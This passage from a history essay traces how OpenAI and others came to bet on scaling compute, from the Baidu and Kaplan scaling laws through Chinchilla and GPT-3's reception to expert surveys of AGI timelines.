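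The Baidu researchers had much less evidence than people did in 2020. The largest model in the 2017 study, a speech recognizer, had 193 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 900 times as many. Each model did one job, and none could take on a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Many people had also left the lab before such a system existed, so Baidu's case doesn't show whether the same researchers would have changed their minds after trying GPT-3.

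## OpenAI's bet on compute and the Kaplan scaling laws

Baidu had scaling curves but did not bet on AGI, while OpenAI made that bet before it measured the curves. By the middle of 2017, OpenAI's leaders believed that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computers. In January 2020, Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues published the scaling laws that people now usually cite as the reason for the bet.

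### How compute overtook ideas

The best evidence is a set of emails that OpenAI (2024) released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during a legal fight with Musk, one of its founders. OpenAI chose the emails and redacted parts of them, so the record is incomplete. But they were written at the time, which makes them better evidence of what people believed than interviews given after ChatGPT's release.

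In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He wrote that big computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people.

By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. The change was partly technical. A lab with many chips could once run many experiments at the same time but could not run one large experiment quickly, so universities could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) in a single experiment a hundred times larger than one machine could handle in similar time. OpenAI saw the benefit in Dota 2, a competitive video game that its programs learned by playing against themselves. Even the simplest version, played one-on-one, used more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment, and adding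 more improved the results.

In July Sutskever argued more generally that neural networks had been the right idea all along and that slow computers might explain every past failure of AI. He compared computers to particle accelerators, since cleverness can't help a physicist whose machine is too small. He also thought that breakthroughs came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of anything slower, which meant that hardware limited what they could discover.

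He expected chips for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. At that rate, an overnight experiment might be large enough for AGI in as little as four years. He expected finding the right algorithm to take another two to four, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025. He had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". His immediate request was much smaller. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and he wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million plus running expenses. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000.

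This was still a weaker claim than the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. Sutskever listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could apply what it had learned to unfamiliar situations, and assumed researchers with enough hardware would find them. He also expected AGI to emerge from programs competing in simulated worlds, not from language models. Some of his shorter-term forecasts were badly wrong. He thought robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that AI would consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by 2020.

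In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-against-one Dota, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The following January Greg Brockman, another founder, reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people were very interested in investing. He cited Dota and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as proof that the approach worked. Brockman didn't claim that anyone had committed money, and he was trying to keep Musk on board. But if he was right, OpenAI's founders could use results from games to convince potential investors that AGI might be near, two years before the scaling laws were published.

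### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei reached a similar conclusion in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in February 2026 to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Its claim was that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. Amodei recalled listing seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
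3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or winning a game
6. and 7. two technical conditions, to do with normalization, that keep the calculation numerically stable as it grows

Amodei considers this the same hypothesis as "The Bitter Lesson", which Sutton published later. Amodei's version is more useful to a lab because it lists what to increase and what can go wrong. The third item fits the history of the first GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other text. GPT-2 learned from web pages on many subjects, and Amodei says that generalization began there. When he gave it a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough regression it had not been taught to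 do.

He may remember the document as neater than it was. He dates it to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in 2018. Either date is well before the scaling laws.

Amodei also told Patel that when he first saw "the scaling" in 2019, he wasn't sure about it. He gave it about a 50% chance, which he thought was far more than anyone else did. This is more cautious than his other accounts, in which he was convinced by 2017. The accounts are consistent if he believed early on that compute was what mattered, but gave language models even odds of reaching AGI only after GPT-2.

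### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published in May 2018, estimates how many calculations went into well-known AI systems. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, five years later, took about 300,000 times as much. Compute in the largest training runs had therefore doubled every 3.4 months.

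OpenAI later corrected some of these figures. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original text, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, the historical trend in chips. At the 18-month rate, compute would have grown 12-fold. The corrected text uses a two-year doubling time instead, which gives a sevenfold increase.

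The bigger problem was that the trend stopped. OpenAI had written that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would end in the short term. But *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At the old pace it would have doubled more than ten times, growing over a thousandfold. OpenAI had expected companies to pay for larger runs if the economic incentive was strong enough, but for three years few did.

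The analysis also covers only what went into AI systems. It states that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many areas, but does not measure how much better. An appendix lists important results that needed little compute, including the transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress meant work on safety and misuse had to start immediately. The acknowledgments in "AI and Compute" include Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, an AI forecasting project that grew out of the community concerned about AI risk. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and referred readers to Moravec for the history of AI's slow decades.

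### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the missing measurement of performance. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode vocabulary and word position. They varied the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, drawing it from about 16 billion words of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted.

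They found three power laws. Each one applies when the other two quantities aren't holding the model back:

| What limits the model | Loss | Range measured | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | A factor of a million | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Tokens of data (*D*) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | Over a factor of 100 | 20% | 1,500 times |
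| Compute in petaflop/s-days (*C*) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | A factor of 100 million | 11% | 1 million times |

For example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of data should have a loss of (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076, or about 2.30. The large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The compute law assumes that the lab chooses the best model size for its budget.

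The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower ones. An older kind of network, the LSTM, predicted the first words of a passage as well as a transformer did but fell behind on later words. So the transformer was a real improvement, but once a lab had it, enlarging it helped much more than redesigning it. This was good evidence for Amodei's claim about cleverness, at least for one type of task.

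The returns are poor by most standards, since halving the loss takes a million times the compute. The result is still impressive because the researchers saw no bend in the line over eight orders of magnitude. They compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules. They also admitted they had no theory to explain the laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

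"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" doesn't mention AGI. Its boldest claims are that larger models will keep getting better and that "big models may be more important than big data". Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that a smooth curve can hide sudden changes in kind, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Although this remark isn't a forecast, a reader who already expected AGI could find it encouraging.

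Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their laws would have to fail. Under their recommendations, the amount of data grows slowly as compute increases, and the data law limits how far that much data can lower the loss. The compute law predicts that the loss keeps falling at its usual rate, so at some point it predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, although each figure could be off by a factor of ten. They speculated that a model at this point would have learned everything reliable that text contains.

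### The curve at GPT-3's scale

A few months later OpenAI tested the trend far beyond the range of the original measurements. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest was GPT-3. They fitted this curve to the results:

loss = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73.

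With a thousand times the compute, the loss would fall by a further factor of 1,000^−0.048, or 0.718, to about 1.24. A loss of 1.73 means the model typically gives the correct next token a chance of about 18%. At a loss of 1.24, that chance is about 29%.

The calculation doesn't show what a model with that loss could do, and it wasn't certain that a model could reach it. The predicted loss of 1.24 is well below the 1.7 at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down. Taken literally, their estimate meant the trend would end at less than three times GPT-3's compute.

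When Brown and colleagues ran the test, the power law held for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. A published trend that holds over such a large extrapolation is stronger evidence than any fit to existing data.

### How Chinchilla changed the advice

Kaplan and colleagues also told labs how to use a fixed amount of compute. A lab with ten times the compute should make its model about five times as large and train it on only twice the data. It should also stop training early, when the loss is still about 10% above the lowest the model could reach. They estimated that this would take 65% less compute than researchers typically used to reach the same loss.

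OpenAI followed the advice with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. One of the smaller GPT-3 models had nearly ten times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, a well-known language model of the time, but took about the same compute to train. OpenAI trained the full-size GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In 2022 DeepMind concluded that this was far too few. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports experiments with over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, DeepMind's team estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in three ways. It trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data, compared models of different sizes at the same compute, and fitted a formula for the loss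 to all the results. The team concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much data.

The formula shows why. It adds the familiar floor to a term for size and a term for data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less data. The lab should enlarge the model until enlarging it further would raise the data term by as much as it lowers the size term. The measured exponents α and β are nearly equal, and if they are treated as equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (*B*/*A*)^(1/α) at any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that this ratio is about 20 when the exponent is 0.35 and *B* is about 2.85 times *A*.

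DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with as much compute as it had used for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Gopher on about 300 billion. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. By the same rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

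One likely cause of the error is that Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models on the same long schedule, which gradually reduced the size of each adjustment to the model over 250,000 steps. Partway through such a run, a model performs worse than it would have if the schedule had been set to end at that point. This distorts any comparison between the benefits of a larger model and those of longer training.

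The best ratio isn't always 20 either. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports that it is lower for higher-quality data. Many labs now deliberately go above 20. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that a small model with extra training is cheaper to run, which matters when millions of people use it.

The Chinchilla paper corrected the Kaplan paper's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data, but not its main claim that loss falls predictably as compute increases. Loss fell slightly faster when labs divided compute well. GPT-3, OpenAI's most important model, was impressive even though OpenAI had trained it on advice that was substantially wrong.

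### Who the authors were, and why they scaled

Four of the scaling-laws paper's ten authors later co-founded Anthropic: Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei. So did six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, the same four plus Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark, though some lists of Anthropic's founders leave out Mann. Their role was larger than these counts suggest, since Kaplan and McCandlish led the scaling research under Amodei's guidance, and Brown and Mann are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper. In the scaling-laws paper, Kaplan and colleagues thanked Christiano, Olah and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the early work on AI risk.

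However, Alec Radford, who started GPT, had no comparable ties to people concerned about AI risk, and Sutskever had argued for more compute based on a general view of how AI progresses.

There is good evidence that safety was one of Amodei's reasons for scaling. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, one of his teams was training AI systems from human preferences in 2017, and had taught a simulated figure to do backflips. He wanted to try the method on a model that could discuss human values, but GPT-1 was too weak, so this safety research needed a larger model. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with".

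Amodei's second argument was about timing. After GPT-2, OpenAI warned publicly that such models could be dangerous. By Hao's account, Amodei told colleagues that OpenAI should respond by scaling up as fast as possible while holding back the release. If OpenAI was ahead, it would have time to make the model safe before a less careful competitor caught up. This argument works only if someone else was going to scale soon anyway.

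Hao also reports other motives. Amodei had come to think language models were perhaps the fastest route to AGI. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

The emails show the same mixture of motives. In November 2015 Altman proposed that OpenAI's board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever and Brockman later told Musk that they all feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, which gave them a safety reason to build AGI first. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", but he wrote it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so safety also helped OpenAI's reputation.

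It is hard to say how much each motive contributed, because a person who wants to build AGI has an incentive to believe that building it is the safe choice. But Amodei's concern about safety at least came before GPT and so did not begin as a justification for it. He co-wrote his paper on AI accidents in 2016.

Some people who share these worries now think the effort backfired. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj argues that a few effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning) worked out the scaling laws early. He writes that this "derisked" training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which nobody would otherwise have been willing to undertake. He concedes that it might all have happened anyway.

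His claim is too strong. Baidu had published predictable scaling curves in 2017, and no company had responded with an enormous training run. OpenAI also had people who wanted AGI and were prepared to spend on it. The scaling laws may have helped these people defend the spending, but would have had little effect without them.

### Belief before the curves

The scaling laws may have helped change Kaplan's mind, but they can't have created the belief in AGI among OpenAI's leaders, who had it by 2017. They also didn't persuade the first big investor, Microsoft, which had already committed its money in 2019. They had more influence on what OpenAI built. In 2017 the plan was self-play and robots, and in December 2018 Altman's update to Musk still began with Dota and a robot hand. He mentioned language further down, hoping for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year. By 2020 OpenAI's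 largest training run was for a language model.

Even at OpenAI, the scaling curves were not the only reason for the bet on compute. Hao writes that many people there doubted that language would lead far until GPT-2 made them reconsider. In a passage that henryaj quotes, she describes Amodei's plan to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one model. Many researchers doubted that the plan would work, and some wanted to scale more gradually. They had better access to the evidence than almost anyone, since their lab was measuring the scaling laws, but the plan still needed the support of the company's leaders to go ahead.

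If the loss had stopped improving at 100 million parameters, OpenAI would probably not have built GPT-3. But Sutskever's confidence in compute had come from results other than the scaling curves, and he kept it after his forecasts about robotics failed. So he and his colleagues would most likely have gone back to self-play and looked for something else to scale.

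## GPT-3 and what AI researchers made of it

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, researchers elsewhere could judge for themselves how much a model's abilities improved as its loss fell. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of text. Most of the text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

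### Learning from the prompt

At the time, labs usually had to train a general language model on ordinary text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labeled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task.

GPT-3 could often do without the second stage. In few-shot learning, the user writes a few solved examples into the prompt and the model continues the text. One of OpenAI's tests was to remove stray symbols from a word. The prompt contained lines such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession" and ended with a new garbled word and an equals sign. The most likely continuation of such a list is the corrected word, so a model that predicts text well should produce it. The model's parameters don't change, and it keeps nothing from the prompt afterwards.

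GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles when given only an instruction, 45% with one solved example, and 67% with 100. Such puzzles are unlikely to appear on the web, so Brown and colleagues thought the model was probably learning the task from the prompt. But it must have learned to translate during training, so translation examples only show it which skill to use. Brown and colleagues did not determine how much of few-shot learning was of each kind.

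GPT-3's scores varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 86% | 68%, the previous best |
| Trivia questions | 71% | 68%, a fine-tuned system that could look things up |
| Analogies from an American college entrance test | 65% | 57%, the average applicant |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | About 50%, the version with 13 billion parameters |
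| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests | 72 | 89, the best fine-tuned model |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49% | 50%, guessing |
| Spelling a reversed word forward | 0.4% | The smaller versions couldn't do it either |

GPT-3 got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right, but memorization doesn't explain its success with shorter ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. For some other tests, a software bug had left test material in the training data, but in most cases this made little difference to the scores.

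The most striking result for a general reader was probably that people could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. OpenAI showed people articles and asked whether a human or a machine had written each one. They were right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles, compared with 86% for those by a deliberately bad model.

### What few-shot learning added to the loss curve

The loss curve supported the claim that larger models predict better. Few-shot learning was evidence for the next claim, that better prediction leads to general ability. GPT-2 had answered 4% of a set of factual questions correctly. GPT-3 answered 15% with no examples and 30% with examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained it to answer questions. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples, so larger models were also better at using those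 examples.

Brown and colleagues present this as a hypothesis they had set out to test. Another group of language researchers had recently argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", citing the last-word test, on which the latest doubling in model size had added only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 raised the record on the same test by 18 points.

The GPT-3 paper makes no forecast of AGI. Brown and colleagues warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", because the training objective gives every token equal weight and the model has no experience of the physical world. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and it was trained on far more text than any person reads in a lifetime. They suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and objectives learned from people. In print, OpenAI's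 researchers were closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis than to the strong one.

### A disappointing paper

Gwern Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the GPT-3 paper appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains. Branwen was one of the keenest advocates of scaling and wrote this two years later, so it isn't a neutral account. But the essay Branwen cites as typical gives specific reasons for the scoffing.

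The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who worked with language models and had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020) within days of GPT-3's release and posted it on LessWrong. The post starts from the objection that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, and that everyone in the field already knew from GPT-2 that enlarging a transformer works surprisingly well.

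nostalgebraist also found the evidence of learning from examples thin. On SuperGLUE, one example helped, but further examples added little. The arithmetic prompts contained 50 solved sums, although anyone who can add shouldn't need a fiftieth. The most interesting experiment gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and asked for a sentence using it. OpenAI reported only a handful of attempts, all successful, and treated the result as a sideshow. And few-shot learning didn't look useful in practice, since a few days spent preparing a dataset for fine-tuning usually gave better results.

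Some readers replied that the essay missed the point, which was where the trend led. In their view, the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scaling up the same design would bring more general abilities, and GPT-3 had confirmed it. nostalgebraist answered by pointing to the plots in the GPT-3 paper's appendix. On many tests, the few-shot curve had almost flattened by 175 billion parameters and was still well below the fine-tuned models. On others it was too noisy to read, though on some it was still rising. The loss curve was much smoother than any of these test curves.

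A year later, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, the same critic, writing as nost (2021), accepted most of the case for scaling. The critic agreed that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities, but still questioned whether those abilities would arrive fast enough to matter. The only evidence the critic saw that they would was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2. But on most tests GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, so either prompts revealed only a small part of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added hardly any intelligence.

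The later evidence favors the first possibility. nost published the draft in November 2021 with a correction, because a newer way of tuning prompts had brought GPT models level with BERT models of similar size. In the draft, nost predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal" and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The prediction about reasoning has failed, since models have constructed mathematical proofs with the help of further training methods. But it was a reasonable reading of the paper in 2020, and it came from someone who knew the technology well, took part in a forum where AGI was an everyday subject, and accepted the scaling curve.

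### When people could try it

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3 through an online service. The tests in the GPT-3 paper gave little idea of what using the model was like, and Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* recommends looking at samples of its writing instead. Branwen writes that such samples impressed people for months. By the end of the year the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected it all along.

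*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes GPT-3's few-shot learning as "surprising behavior" that was mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop summary, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from using a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. But people who attend a workshop on large language models are not typical of AI researchers.

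Researchers could be impressed by GPT-3 without believing in scaling. In May 2022, Gwern Branwen still called scaling "a minority paradigm" and wrote that the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it.

### Surveys before and after GPT-3

Surveys are a better guide to what most researchers thought. The main series comes from Katja Grace's AI Impacts, so some of the best evidence about the field's opinion also comes from people with ties to groups concerned about AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. In each round, respondents were told to assume that science continued without major disruption and estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is a higher bar than AGI.

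Other researchers ran a similar survey in late 2019, a few months before GPT-3, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the results. They asked about machines that can do all or almost all of the tasks that people do now. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the sample for the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2022 round, which repeated almost all of the 2016 questions.

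| Survey | Who answered | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences as in 2016 | 2060 |
| Fall 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals, of whom 1,714 got this question | 2047 |

GPT-3 came out between the second and third surveys. By the summer of 2022, when researchers answered the third, they had had two years to read about few-shot learning and had seen the larger models that several other labs had built. As a group, they still gave almost the same year as in 2016, before the first GPT existed.

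If GPT-3 had been enough to persuade a typical AI researcher that AGI was near, the 2022 survey should have shown it. GPT-3 may still have changed some minds, since the respondents worked in every part of machine learning and many of them may never have used a language model. Forecasts might also have moved later without GPT-3. Some people answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

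### What language researchers thought of scaling

Researchers who work on language had more reason to pay attention. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, in May and June of that year. Its results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

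One statement in the survey was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. This is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, though it is about language rather than AGI. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the largest such error in the survey. Half thought that some problems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 72% thought the field was putting too much emphasis on scale.

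Even so, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI, and 58% said that AGI should be an important concern for the field. These answers are compatible with the 17%, because a person can accept the weak hypothesis that scale helps a great deal but won't be enough. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and did not ask when it would arrive, so a respondent who saw a significant step could still have thought AGI was a century away.

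The sample had some obvious biases. Americans made up 58% of it but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Scaling got a lot of attention on Twitter, which may be why people overestimated support for it. Only 22% of respondents worked in industry, where companies were training nearly all the largest models. The survey is good evidence that academic experts were unconvinced, but weaker evidence about the labs.

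### The shift of 2023

By the fall of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date in the expert survey had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. This shift took little more than a year, whereas the date had moved by one year in the previous six. The estimate for the full automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier ones, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect.

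The same people changed their minds much less about specific tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The average shift was small partly because they already expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left less room to move. Their general mood might also have changed more than their detailed judgments.

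It is hard to tell what changed researchers' views. ChatGPT was not much of a technical advance. Gwern Branwen, in a later note, calls it a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, and says that nobody inside or outside OpenAI expected the reaction. It did, however, put a language model in front of researchers who had never tried one. GPT-4 was a real advance and gave them new evidence, but 2023 was also the year of two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI, which Grace and colleagues list among the events before their survey. When most researchers changed their views, they had stronger results and were also hearing more from people worried about risk, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

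The survey by Grace and colleagues does suggest that respondents had not adopted the scaling hypothesis. It asked, for each of five inputs, how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of that input. Cheaper computing mattered most in the answers, and researcher effort and better algorithms mattered least. The differences were fairly small, however, and Grace and colleagues conclude that the answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

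### How far to trust the dates

The wording of a question can move these dates by more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years in which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success, and their combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of success within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and their combined answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. The headline figure combines the two groups. The dates for "every task" and "all occupations" are about 70 years apart, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published years depend on judgment calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

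Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll, taken years before GPT-3, in which respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. That is earlier than machine learning authors said in 2022. The poll's sample included people who had attended AGI conferences, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* notes that these groups gave the earliest dates.

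These problems affect the level of the forecasts more than the change between rounds, because the series kept its questions nearly constant. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes response bias less of a worry. The predicted years deserve little weight, but the difference between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is probably real.

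Later surveys don't show that researchers came to accept the scaling hypothesis either. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Language researchers answered a different question in 2022, but in both surveys about three quarters or more of the respondents doubted that scale would be enough.

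The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run that April and May. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a very good professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

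The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. Counting the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the year by which experts saw even odds falls between 2050 and 2065. The median expert therefore did not expect AGI soon, even after six years of models much stronger than GPT-3.

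### The 2020 forecast from a risk-concerned funder

The best-known forecast from the time of GPT-3 came from Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" was a more careful version of Moravec's brain arithmetic. Cotra made several estimates of the compute needed to train an AGI, most of them based on the human brain. One much larger estimate covered everything animal brains had computed over the course of evolution. She averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and calculated that someone could first afford that much compute in the 2050s.

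Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at Cotra's forecast in February 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and is a leading figure on the rationalist forums, thinks Cotra was right that compute would drive progress and roughly right about how much companies would spend. He thinks her main mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She relied on one study by OpenAI researchers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra suspected that progress toward AGI would be slower than progress on a simple benchmark, so she assumed about 30% a year. The figure for leading models turned out to be about 200%.

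Together, Cotra's estimates implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that reaching AGI requires about a trillionfold increase in effective compute, which would take about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. Cotra's own calculation was more complicated, but a later version of her model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates.

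*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle whether she did until AGI exists. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had led her to choose a date late enough to seem respectable. Alexander doubted it, because there was only one relevant study she could have used. If the reader was right, opinion in the wider field was pushing the forecasts of people worried about AI risk later.

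Cotra worked for a funder that took AI risk seriously, knew the scaling laws well enough to comment on the paper, and had seen GPT-3. But her central estimate was only about ten years earlier than that of ordinary machine learning researchers, though the two estimates were for somewhat different milestones. She disagreed with them much more about whether compute was the right thing to measure, which she thought it was. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, she moved her estimate to 2040 and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than new events.

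### The forecasting record

Expectations about specific results also moved earlier. In 2023 researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2050. Two years later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The later question set a lower bar because substantial help also counted.

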